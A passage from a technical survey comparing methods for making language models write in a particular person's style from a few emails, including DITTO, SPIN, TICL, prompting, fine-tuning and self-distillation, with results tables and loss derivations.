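| Mistral, seven examples in the prompt | 46.9 | 40.4 |
| SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 |

Averaged over the two sets, DITTO won 77.1% of its comparisons. That was 11.7 percentage points more than SFT, 18.3 more than few-shot GPT-4 (GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt), and 20.2 more than SPIN. (One passage in the paper gives the gap to SPIN as 9.3 points, but this doesn't match its results table.) All of DITTO's leads were statistically significant except its lead over few-shot GPT-4 on emails and blog posts.

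Among the ten writers of emails and blog posts, SFT's win rate ranged from 18.1% to 86.1%, while DITTO's ranged from 58.3% to 81.9%. SFT did worse than Mistral given no examples for two of those writers, who account for more than half of DITTO's lead over SFT on this set. Without them, the lead shrinks to about 8.5 points. DITTO still beat SFT for 18 of the 20 writers and tied for one, but its main advantage for someone with seven emails may be that it rarely fails badly.

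To check how reliable GPT-4 is as a judge, Shaikh and colleagues tested it on 950 pairs of human texts on the same topic, one by the right writer and one by someone else. It chose correctly 81.8% of the time. When the alternative was an email or essay that GPT-4 had written without examples, it chose the human's text 98.8% of the time.

The second figure is partly reassuring, because a strong bias towards machine-written text would have helped the GPT-4 baselines. But the judge is clearly better at telling a person from a machine than at telling two people apart, so a method could win many comparisons by sounding less like a chatbot without sounding much like the particular author.

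The news articles are probably also a weaker test of style than the emails. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) scored imitations with programs that guess the author of a text, counting a success when the right author was among their top five guesses. On the same news collection, GPT-4o scored 83.9% without examples and 86.6% with five. On the Enron company emails, five examples raised its score from 28.6% to 59.7%. One likely explanation for the high news score without examples is that journalists cover regular subjects, so an article's topic can identify its author. DITTO's GPT-4 judge is a different measure and did not rate the articles written without examples highly, but these results suggest giving the email figures more weight.

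### The study with people

In the 16-person study described earlier, participants often wrote their demonstrations by editing a draft from GPT-4, changing nearly half of it on average. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT won 55.5%, and GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt won 51.6%. GPT-4 won 46.9% with a prompt that the participants wrote and refined, and 27.3% with neither the demonstrations nor that prompt.

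DITTO's lead over every other method was statistically significant. This result is also the most relevant evidence for the person with seven emails, because the participants were judging emails meant to be in their own voice. Their own prompts did poorly even though many of them already knew how to prompt a model. But 16 people recruited through Twitter are a small and unusual group, and nobody compared DITTO's emails with ones the participants had written for the same tasks.

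A larger experiment, *PRISM-X* (2026), also found that people like models tuned to individual users. Participants saw one response from each of four models and picked their favourite. A model that learns ten special tokens for each user came first in 31.8% of trials, against 25% by chance. This supports personal fine-tuning in general more than it supports DITTO, because the experiment didn't test learning from demonstrations.

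### Which parts of the method matter

Shaikh and colleagues removed or changed one part of DITTO at a time and measured the win rate on emails and blog posts.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1 |
| No between-model pairs | 68.1 |
| No replay pairs | 63.6 |
| All model answers written at the start | 57.3 |
| Reference model updated every round | 45.8 |

The between-model pairs, which make up most of the possible pairs, contributed only two points. Having the model write new answers during training mattered much more. When it wrote all its answers at the start, the losing emails soon stopped resembling anything it would still write.

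Updating the reference model hurt performance the most, lowering it by 24 points, probably because of overfitting. With a fixed reference, the loss pushes less on a pair as its margin grows. If the reference moves to the current model after each round, every margin returns to zero and the push returns to full strength, so the model can keep moving towards the same seven emails.

Four rounds gave a win rate 31.5% higher in relative terms than one round, but performance got worse beyond six. Having the model write ten answers per demonstration instead of two raised the win rate by 21% and made the results vary less between writers, while more than ten made little difference.

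Most of the benefit came from the first three demonstrations. Compared with training on a single demonstration, the win rate was about 5% higher with two, 12% higher with three and 15% higher with seven. Someone with only three emails could reasonably try DITTO, though these figures are averages over ten writers and don't show how often it would fail.

The demonstrations also seem to work better when they resemble one another. A language model scored how cohesive each author's set was, and the scores correlated at 0.42 with DITTO's gain over prompting. With 20 authors, a correlation of that size would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. If the effect is real, it conflicts with *LIMA*'s advice to choose varied prompts. Training separate adapters on emails to colleagues and emails to customers may work better, but few people have enough emails for both.

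The base version of Mistral, which did badly against DITTO after SFT, did no better with the demonstrations in its prompt, winning 9.4% of comparisons. Shaikh and colleagues did not run DITTO from the base model, so the test doesn't show whether training against the model's own answers could have partly made up for the missing instruction tuning.

### Demonstrations against pairwise preferences

DPO's training data usually comes from showing someone pairs of model answers and asking which they prefer. Labelling a pair takes less effort than writing an email. Shaikh and colleagues compared labelling pairs with writing demonstrations. One member of the team wrote four demonstrations, two for each of two short email tasks, and labelled 500 pairs of emails that Mistral had written.

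DPO on the 500 pairs did no better than DITTO with four demonstrations. Fine-tuning Mistral on the demonstrations before it generated the pairs made the preferences more useful, but 500 of them still weren't enough to match DITTO.

A person can only choose between the emails the model generates. Suppose the model gives the author's sign-off a 1% probability. Only about 2% of pairs will have it in one email and not the other, so about ten of 500 choices would give any information about it. If the author uses the sign-off every time, a single demonstration shows it. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations first might raise the probability to 30%, which would make 42% of pairs informative.

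This experiment involved one person, who had also helped design the method, and each comparison used only 20 pairs of outputs. It shows that preferences between stock emails can be nearly useless, but it can't establish how many preferences a demonstration is worth in general.

A user's preferences can be much more useful to a model that has already learned from other people's preferences. *P-GenRM* (2026) trained a reward model to predict which of two chatbot answers a given user would prefer. Its accuracy was 59.8% with one earlier choice from each user, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four, compared with 50% for guessing. But predicting a choice between two finished answers is easier than writing in someone's voice, and the person with seven emails would need access to a reward model of this kind.

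### SPIN and the target it converges to

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, a few months before DITTO came out. They describe it as a game between two versions of one model. The old version writes answers meant to pass for human ones, and the new version learns to tell the two kinds apart. The loss is almost the same as DITTO's, with the demonstration as the winner and a model answer as the loser. The main differences are that SPIN updates its reference model every round and never compares two model answers with each other.

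Chen and colleagues designed SPIN for far more data than a few examples. They started with a 7B model already fine-tuned with SFT on about 200,000 conversations, and had it answer 50,000 of the same prompts. Over four rounds, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, although further SFT on the same data had stopped helping. The first round added 2.7 points, and each later round added less. The smallest set they tried had 14,000 examples.

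They prove that SPIN stops only when the model's distribution matches the distribution of the demonstrations, provided that some setting of the weights can match it. If each round trains to its optimum, the new model is

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ plays the part of $\beta$. Suppose six of the seven emails open with "Hey", the model starts at 30%, and $\lambda$ is 2. The share of "Hey" goes to 62% after one round, then 76%, then 81%, on its way to 86%. If all seven emails open that way, it goes to 100% in the first round, although the author's true rate is 80%.

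So with enough rounds, SPIN converges to the same result as SFT. With 50,000 conversations that is a good result, and Chen and colleagues mainly worry that it limits quality. With seven emails, a model that fully converged would recite them. This fits DITTO's results, in which SPIN scored below plain SFT on both sets of writers. DITTO carries the same risk if it runs for too long. Its fixed reference and 40-step limit slow the model's convergence to the seven texts, but most of its pairs still train the model toward them.

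### When the model's answer is just as good

The premise holds very well at the start of training. GPT-4 preferred a human's real text to a stock GPT-4 answer in nearly every comparison. As the model improves, more of its answers should match or beat the demonstration, but DITTO still labels all of them as losers. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), whose first author also worked on DITTO, reran DITTO on writers from the same two collections. Its judge preferred DITTO's text to the author's own in 25% of comparisons on emails and essays and 10% on news articles. The judge scored similarity of style, so the share of emails that the author would like as much as their own could be higher.

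The loss is computed on individual pairs, but the premise is only about average reward. Shaikh and colleagues point out that the average loss over pairs is never lower than the loss on the average reward gap, so reducing the pairwise loss lowers an upper bound on the other. For example, if the author's email beats one model answer by 3 points of reward and loses to another by 1, the average gap is 1 and its loss is 0.31, while the average loss over the two pairs is 0.68. The bound is correct, but the difference between those numbers comes almost entirely from the pair with the wrong label, and some of the training will go toward fitting that label.

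Spreadsheet formulas are a clear example of this problem. SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 give the same result, but if the model writes one and the reference answer is the other, SPIN treats the model's formula as wrong. The roles may be reversed in another example, so training raises the probability of the same formula in one case and lowers it in the other. *FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) fixes this by running each formula. A formula that gives the wrong result counts fully as a bad example, while one that gives the right result in a different form gets at most a quarter of the weight. On a benchmark of about 70,000 examples, 87.1% of the method's formulas gave the correct result, 6 points more than with SFT. The 87.1% also includes the effect of a vote among several candidate formulas.

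We can't test whether two emails are equivalent by running them. The person could read the model's answers and remove the good ones before training, but that gives up DITTO's main convenience.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in general terms in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. They argue that some demonstrations are no better than the model's own answers, and that the reward implied by the model can overfit to these comparisons. SPIN does not limit how large that reward can grow. They add a penalty on large rewards, which keeps the ideal reward within fixed limits, so a few misleading pairs should have less influence.

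Using the between-model pairs also requires assuming that each round produces a better model than the last. This assumption failed in DITTO's experiments, where the win rate fell by 3.4% in the second round before rising again. During that drop, training favored the worse model's answers over the better one's. The harm was probably small because these pairs make up only a tenth of each batch.

Shaikh and colleagues also prove that DITTO can, in some conditions, do better than the demonstrations. This happens, for example, when the best possible model scores above the average demonstration, even after subtracting its KL penalty, and the trained model is closer to that best model than to the reference. Nobody can check these conditions for a real person, because the person's reward function is unknown. And if the expert is defined so that no model can beat the author on average, a model can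 only beat these seven particular texts, perhaps because the author wrote some of them in a hurry.

### Later versions of the idea

Later work has focused on making SPIN more stable. *SPACE* (2025) replaces SPIN's loss with noise-contrastive estimation, which learns a distribution by distinguishing real samples from artificial ones, and proves that the new method converges stably.

T-SPIN (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Triplets Better Than Pairs*) is closer to DITTO. If the model's answer is the same as the demonstration, the margin between them is zero whatever the weights are, so the model learns nothing from the pair. T-SPIN therefore adds a second comparison, which favors the current model's answer over one from the original model. This is much like DITTO's between-model pairs, except that the losing answer always comes from the original model.

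In a test on ten benchmarks, SPIN's average peaked at 41.1% in the third round and fell to 40.6% by the fifth. T-SPIN's average rose in every round and reached 43.5%, or 41.8% without the extra comparison. The extra comparison seems to have mattered more here than between-model pairs did in DITTO, but the experiments differ in almost every other respect. The training set in this test had 50,000 examples, and the smallest training set had 14,000.

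T-SPIN also removes the reference model and compares plain log-probabilities, to avoid the problem in the earlier example, where the author's email had become much more probable but was still less probable than the stock one. In SPIN's first round of updating its reference, nearly half of the cases had this mismatch between reward and probability. Removing the reference improved the scores, whereas DITTO's worst result came from updating it. These findings may not conflict, because 50,000 demonstrations are mostly enough to keep a model general, while with only seven emails the fixed reference is one of the few things keeping it general.

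### Forgetting, and a single model family

DITTO makes the model worse at other things. Mistral solved 31% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, before training and 13% after DITTO training on one randomly chosen writer. Shaikh and colleagues report that the trained models often refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." The model seems to have learned more than a writing style, perhaps also inferring what a person who writes that way can do.

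Their remedy depends on being able to switch the LoRA adapter off. Before each request, the original model sees the demonstrations and the new task, and decides whether the adapter should be on or off for the answer. This brought the HumanEval score back to 31%, so the original model must have turned the adapter off for the programming problems. Programming is easy to tell apart from email, but a formal letter to a customer is harder. The original model would probably turn the adapter on because the task looks like the demonstrations, and the letter could come out as casual as an email to a colleague.

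The other large gap is in the models tested. All of DITTO's training runs used Mistral 7B, and Shaikh and colleagues say they lacked the resources to try other families or sizes. Cho and colleagues' later run also used Mistral. Mistral may be an unusually easy case, because version 0.3 had no RLHF. If the same is true of version 0.2, which DITTO used, the method has not yet been tested on a model with a style instilled by RLHF.

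*YNTP-100* (Ding and Ito, 2025) would make it easier to test DITTO more widely. It collects several days of replies from 100 people writing in English, Chinese or Japanese, and compares how well models from several companies predict each person's next replies. One of its methods is DPO with the personal reply preferred over a generic one, which is close to DITTO's starting point but lacks its repeated rounds. Running DITTO on the same people's replies would show how much those rounds add in a model other than Mistral.

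## Keeping the examples in the prompt

DITTO needs a model whose weights the user can train, and many of the strongest models run only on a company's servers. Someone with seven emails can still use one of those models through few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning. The weights $\theta$ stay as they are, and the model writes from

$$P_\theta(y\mid x_1,y_1,\ldots,x_7,y_7,x)$$

where each $x_i$ is a past request, $y_i$ is the email that answered it, and $x$ is the new request. Seven emails ending in "Cheers" make "Cheers" more likely at the end of the eighth. The model forgets nothing, and the person can replace an email at any time.

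The main drawback is that the model has to process the emails again for every request. Seven emails of 200 tokens add 1,400 tokens each time. Fine-tuning on them for ten epochs processes 14,000 tokens once, and ten requests with the emails in the prompt process the same number, although companies charge more for a training token than for a prompt token. With prompt caching, the provider stores the model's intermediate results for the unchanging part of the prompt and charges less to reuse them.

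Every model also has a context window, the most text it can take in at once, but seven emails fit easily within it. With so few examples, a more serious problem is that the model may not follow them closely. The Spectrum Suite results suggest that instruction tuning makes this more likely.

### TICL, or DITTO without the training

Cho and colleagues designed Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning (TICL) to get some of DITTO's benefits from a model whose weights they couldn't change. TICL builds a long prompt in six steps.

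1. The program sets one of the author's emails aside and puts the others in the prompt as examples.
2. The model answers the request behind the missing email without seeing the real one.
3. The same model then compares its attempt with the real email. It lists the differences in style, suggests edits and decides whether the attempt already matches.
4. If the attempt doesn't match, the program adds it and the critique to the prompt beneath the real email, under the label "Stylistically Inconsistent Writing". If it does match, the program discards it.
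5. The program repeats this with the next email and goes through the whole set four times.
6. Along the way, it tests the growing prompt on two more texts by the author and keeps the version that does best.

Discarding good attempts avoids a weakness of DITTO, which labels every answer from the model as worse than the demonstration. However, the model decides which of its own attempts are good, so it could discard one that the author would reject. The program handles one email at a time because the model tended to repeat the same mistakes when it answered all the requests at once.

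Four passes through seven emails can add at most 28 failed attempts to the prompt. If each is 200 tokens long and has a 100-token critique, the prompt grows to about 9,800 tokens, seven times its original length. Because of the check in step 6, the method used nine texts per author, so someone with only seven emails would have to build the prompt from five of them or skip the check.

### Win rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet

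Cho and colleagues tested TICL on ten journalists and ten writers of emails and essays. A GPT-4o judge read five texts by an author, then chose which of two new texts was closer in style. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| Model and prompt | Against DITTO, emails and essays | Against DITTO, news | Against the author, emails and essays | Against the author, news |
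|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 9.0 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o, examples | 42.5 | 76.5 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0 | 82.5 | 31.0 | 28.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, no examples | 12.0 | 54.0 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, examples | 74.0 | 86.5 | 43.5 | 53.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 79.5 | 91.5 | 54.5 | 57.0 |

TICL's four win rates against DITTO average 76.6%. TICL also did better than plain examples in every comparison, but the examples themselves made a much bigger difference than what TICL adds to them.

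Describing the style worked far worse than showing examples of it. Cho and colleagues also tried OPRO, in which the model repeatedly rewrites an instruction to get a better score. It produced sensible advice, such as using rhetorical devices and simple sentences. But with that advice in place of examples, neither model won more than 3% of comparisons with DITTO on emails and essays, and neither ever won a comparison with an author. Having the model first write a style guide from the examples did no better than the examples alone in most comparisons.

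Most of TICL's gain over plain examples depended on the critiques. On emails and essays, TICL raised the win rate against the authors' own writing by 11 points for Claude and 10 for GPT-4o. Without the critiques, the gain was only 2.5 points for each model. Leaving out the choice of the best prompt reduced the gain by 8.5 points for GPT-4o but only half a point for Claude. GPT-4o's two reductions add up to more than its whole gain, so they can't be treated as separate contributions from each part of TICL.

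A finished prompt works well only for the model that built it. With Claude's prompt, GPT-4o won 18.3% of comparisons with the authors, less than the 21.0% it won with plain examples. Having Claude critique GPT-4o's own attempts did no harm, so the problem seems to be Claude's failed attempts. A model apparently learns more from its own mistakes than from another model's. Someone who switches to a newer model would therefore have to run TICL again.

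TICL also needs a capable model. In early tests, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-4o mini kept writing in the style of the attempts labelled as bad.

### What the judge was measuring

GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models being judged. This doesn't seem to have decided the results, since Claude did better than GPT-4o. A bigger concern is that TICL's prompts told the model to match the same eight features the judge was told to compare, including length, punctuation and word choice, while DITTO had no such list.

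Cho and colleagues first measured how accurately the judge distinguished each author's real text from someone else's, then kept the ten authors in each collection whose text it identified most reliably. This raised the judge's accuracy from about 90% to about 97%. The results therefore apply to people with a distinctive, consistent style, and many people's emails may not have one.

The judge compared each text with examples from the same set that the model had seen, so Claude's win rates of 54.5% and 57.0% against the authors don't show that it sounds more like them than they do themselves. If all seven emails open with "Hey", as in the earlier example, an imitation that always opens that way would look closer to them than many of the author's other emails do. Overfitting can therefore raise the win rate.

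The news results are even weaker evidence. Claude beat DITTO on news 54% of the time without any examples, and Cho and colleagues suspect that some of the articles were in Claude's training data.

### Can prompting override RLHF after all?

Claude 3 Sonnet, prompted with plain examples, beat DITTO in 74% of comparisons on emails and essays. But DITTO ran on Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, so the comparison changed both the model and the method. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the common claim that prompting can't override the RLHF prior.

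In the table, switching from GPT-4o to Claude with the same examples raised the win rate against DITTO by 31.5 points, while switching from plain examples to TICL raised it by 10.5 points for GPT-4o and 5.5 for Claude. When Shaikh and colleagues used Mistral for both methods, DITTO did much better than examples in the prompt. Cho and colleagues didn't fine-tune GPT-4o or Claude, so we don't know whether fine-tuning would have beaten prompting on a strong model. They did show that a strong model with a good prompt can beat a carefully trained weak model.

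The GPT-4o results support a weaker version of the claim about RLHF. Examples changed its style a good deal, raising its win rate against the authors from 2.5% to 21.0%, but the judge still preferred the author about four times out of five. It also kept using formal connecting words such as "additionally" and "therefore". With TICL it used these less often and wrote "honestly" and "so why" more often. Claude 3 Sonnet came close to even with the authors on plain examples alone, so the difficulty of matching an author's style varies a lot between chat models.

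### Imitating everyday authors

*Catch Me If You Can?* is a broader test with less favorable results. It covers 400 ordinary writers of news, company emails, forum posts and blogs, and six models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Each model was given five randomly chosen texts by one author and a summary of a sixth, and asked to write the sixth in the author's style. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators. The first three columns of figures show how often the right author was among a classifier's top five guesses. The last column gives the share of imitations that GPTZero, an AI-text detector, classified as human-written.

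| Genre | Real texts, right author (%) | No examples, right author (%) | Five examples, right author (%) | Five examples, taken for human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94.9 | 87.7 | 92.2 | 20.5 |
| Emails | 79.8 | 28.9 | 59.6 | 54.3 |
| Forum posts | 89.7 | 19.1 | 35.6 | 20.8 |
| Blogs | 95.5 | 19.6 | 44.3 | 18.7 |

The examples helped in every genre. They helped most with emails, where the model closed more than half of the gap to the real texts. Most of the gap remained in forum posts and blogs, where people write less formally. GPTZero classified at least 99% of the real texts as human. It classified GPT-4o's texts as human much less often than Gemini's, and did so for only 17% of GPT-4o's emails. The team suspects that GPTZero is better at recognising text from OpenAI's models, so the detector may account for part of this difference.

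Raising the number of examples from two to ten made little difference, so having only a few emails may not matter much, but adding more is unlikely to fix a poor imitation. The choice of examples mattered more. With emails on the same topic as the new one, the classifier identified the right author 36% of the time, compared with 69% for random examples, possibly because emails on a single topic show less of the author's range. This finding fits *LIMA*'s advice to choose varied prompts better than it fits the DITTO result, in which similar demonstrations seemed to help.

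Giving the model the opening of the real email, up to 50 words, made the rest more likely to pass as human (46.5% against 36.8% without it), but the classifier recognised the author less often. An email may therefore sound more natural, but not more like its author, if the author writes the first lines. No human readers took part in these tests.

### Twenty excerpts against an author's complete works

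Human readers judged the outputs in the largest comparison between prompting and fine-tuning for style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Writers and models received the same prompt, which contained twenty excerpts by the author being imitated, a description of their style and an outline of what to write.

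The team then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using ordinary SFT on the author's complete works. They split the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained each copy to write the excerpt when prompted with its description.

Readers saw a human imitation and an AI imitation side by side, without knowing which was which. They chose the one they thought was better written or, when also shown the author's original, closer in style. The trained readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 people with college degrees.

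The study reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. After fine-tuning, the trained readers' odds ratio for style was 8.16, which means they chose the AI text 74% of the time, not eight times out of nine. The ratio is the odds of choosing the AI text (0.74/0.26, or 2.85) divided by the odds of choosing the human text (0.26/0.74, or 0.35). The table converts the other ratios to percentages in the same way.

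| Readers and question | Prompted models, AI text chosen | Fine-tuned GPT-4o, AI text chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained readers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

The trained readers clearly preferred human writing to the prompted models' writing, and fine-tuning reversed this preference. The general readers had no preference on style even before fine-tuning. This may help explain why TICL looks so good when a model is the judge, since trained readers may notice faults that general readers and model judges would miss.

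*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports on the same writing experiment but counts the majority verdict of three trained readers on each pair. The majority preferred the human text on quality in 82.7% of pairs when the model was prompted, and the AI text in 62% of pairs after fine-tuning.

The prompts held 20 excerpts, while the training sets ranged from two to 22 books. Chakrabarty and Dhillon calculate that fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens on average. At 50,000 to 80,000 words a book, even the two-book training set probably contained at least 150 demonstrations, more than the data-limited case allows. Readers didn't favour the models trained on more books, so a smaller set might work as well, but the experiment can't show whether seven texts would be enough.

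The two conditions differed in other ways too. Only GPT-4o was fine-tuned, and only for living authors. GPT-4o also corrected errors and awkward phrases in the excerpts written after fine-tuning before readers saw them. The human texts were imitations by other writers, so winning these comparisons is easier than passing for the author.

Still, the experiment shows that plain SFT can remove a chat model's stock style when there are enough examples. Pangram, another program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author.

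All of these style tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may follow examples better. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred passages by AI to passages by people. The quiz measured which writing readers liked, so it is weak evidence of how well models can imitate one person from a few emails.

### The same examples in the prompt and in training

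A fair comparison of the two methods gives both the same examples. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons disagree partly because they were unfair. Some gave fine-tuning more examples or a different model, and others stopped training after a single epoch.

Ghosh and colleagues invented languages whose sentences are strings of symbols built by fixed grammar rules, so that no model could have seen them. They tested 18 base models with up to 13 billion weights, giving them from 1 to 1,024 strings either as training data or in the prompt. A model scored well if it gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with one small edit that broke the rules. For each method, they used the score from the best setting, meaning the best number of epochs for training and of repetitions for the prompt.

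Fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the same language for most models, and its lead grew with more examples. Prompting came close for Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. Repeating the strings in the prompt made the results worse, whereas fine-tuning usually needed several passes over them. When Ghosh and colleagues changed some of the grammar rules, the two methods performed about equally, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original.

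If an eighth email to a colleague is a bit like another string from the same language, and a first email to a customer is like a string from a language with changed rules, then fine-tuning would help more with the email to the colleague. But the models in these tests were not instruction-tuned and had no habits to unlearn in an invented language, so the tests leave out the main difficulty with emails.

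*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash generalized better from invented facts when they were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. In one test, the training sentences gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description, and the model had to pick the name that matched a description. The fine-tuned model was almost always wrong, while the model with the whole dataset in its prompt was nearly perfect. Prompting also did better on 69 small logic puzzles, where the model had to combine two statements into a third.

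Fine-tuning did as well as prompting when the team added the model's own written-out inferences to the training data. In long prompts, the statements interfered with one another, so for the largest datasets the team included only one document in eight. Writing in someone's style doesn't usually require reversing a fact, so these results mainly support the earlier advice to put facts in the prompt.

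Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, work out how much fine-tuning can add when the examples already fit in the prompt. They measure how much a set of examples lowers the model's loss on new text, and show that on average this gain is

$$\text{gain}=I+R-L$$

$I$ is the information about the new text that the model keeps from the examples. $R$ is the KL divergence from the true distribution of such texts to the model's starting predictions, which is what the model could gain by correcting its general habits. $L$ is the loss from failing to make the best use of the information it has kept. $R$ is the same for prompting and fine-tuning. If the examples fit in the context window, prompting keeps all their information, so $I$ is as large as it can be. Fine-tuning can then do better only by making $L$ smaller, and its advantage can't exceed the prompted model's $L$.

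In the sign-off example from the earlier sections, suppose the emails justify predicting "Cheers" 90% of the time and the chat model starts at 20%. The shortfall is 1.15 nats per email. If putting the emails in the prompt raises the prediction to 60%, the shortfall drops to 0.23 nats. Fine-tuning on the same emails could then add at most 0.23 nats to the 0.92 gained from the prompt. This limit doesn't apply to Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, because their fine-tuned models learned from books that were never in the prompt.

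Chlon and Huang tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Fine-tuning beat the prompt by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, and they attribute the difference to general habits that the prompt didn't correct. The chat model's stock style is the same problem. The emails in the prompt are evidence against that style, but the model doesn't make full use of them.

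## Training a model to match its own prompted answers

Putting the seven emails in the prompt changes how a chat model writes, but every request then has to include them. Ordinary SFT removes that need, but it also teaches the model incidental details of the emails. Self-distillation is meant to reproduce the effect of the prompt without either drawback. The same model acts as a teacher, with the emails in its prompt, and as a student, without them. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If this worked perfectly, the student would write as if the emails were in its prompt.

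### Context distillation

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) used a long prompt to make a model behave like a polite, helpful assistant. But the prompt, which contained fourteen example conversations according to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), took up room in the context window and required extra computation on every request.

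Askell and colleagues could have fine-tuned the model on the prompt itself, but training on so little text risks overfitting. They also point out that fine-tuning has a different effect from prompting. If a prompt counts from 1 to 63, the model expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same text learns that counting is common, so it doesn't expect 64 straight away, though it picks up the pattern if the count continues.

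Their alternative, context distillation, trains the model to reproduce the effect of the prompt. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives the loss in a compact form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_0(y\mid t,x)\,\|\,P_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $t$ is the fixed prompt, $P_0$ is the original model, and the average runs over requests $x$. The requests need no answers, because the teacher supplies the target. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) lists several sources of requests, including unlabelled text, strings generated by a rule, and samples from a language model. So a person could keep the seven emails in the teacher's prompt and train the student on hundreds of requests that none of the emails answers.

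Fourteen conversations would count as data-limited, so this is one of the few experiments here close in size to the seven emails. But a base model's training data probably includes a lot of polite, helpful text, and it contains nothing by this author.

### How SDFT works

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) changed context distillation in two ways. Its method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), trains on text the student writes, which makes it on-policy self-distillation. Earlier versions mostly trained on text from the teacher. SDFT also changes the teacher's prompt for each request to include the demonstration that answers that request. Training repeats five steps.

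1. The student answers a prompt from the training set without the demonstration.
2. The teacher receives the same prompt, the demonstration and an instruction to give a response of its own.
3. The teacher writes nothing. It goes through the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's.
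5. The teacher's weights move between 1% and 5% of the way towards the student's new weights.

With $c$ as the demonstration, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,c)}\right]$$

This direction, from student to teacher, is the reverse KL. It penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher gives low probability, but hardly penalises it for producing only some of what the teacher might write. The forward KL, which context distillation uses, penalises the student for those omissions. Shenfeld and colleagues derive SDFT with the reverse KL but found that the forward KL worked best in practice, so the loss in their experiments differs slightly from the one in their theory.

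They also interpret SDFT as reinforcement learning with a hidden reward. The DPO derivation read the RLHF formula backwards to find the reward that a model implies. They do the same, with the current student $\pi_k$ as the reference, and assume that the model with the demonstration in its prompt is the one that maximises the reward. Leaving out constants, the implied reward is

$$r(x,y,c)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}$$

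An answer gets a positive reward if the demonstration makes it more likely. The logarithm splits into a sum over tokens, so each token gets its own reward.

Suppose the student is about to sign off an email. It gives "Cheers" a probability of 20% and "Best regards" 80%, while the teacher, with a demonstration in its prompt, gives "Cheers" 60%.

| Sign-off | Student | Teacher | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
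| "Cheers" | 0.2 | 0.6 | log 3 = 1.10 |
| "Best regards" | 0.8 | 0.4 | log 0.5 = −0.69 |

The reward averages −0.33 over the student's own choices, which is the negative of the reverse KL. With the forward KL and a step size of 1, training raises the score of "Cheers" by the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities, 0.4, and lowers the other score by the same amount. The student's probability of "Cheers" goes from 20% to 36% in one update, compared with 55% under SFT. If the teacher stays fixed, training stops at 60%, where both rewards are zero. SFT on seven emails that all end with "Cheers" keeps pushing the probability towards 100%, although the author's true rate is 90%.

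Like DITTO, SDFT trains on phrases that the author never wrote. If the student opens with "I hope this message finds you well" and a blunt email in the teacher's prompt makes the teacher less likely to use that opening, training makes the student less likely to use it too.

### Is the prompted model a good teacher?

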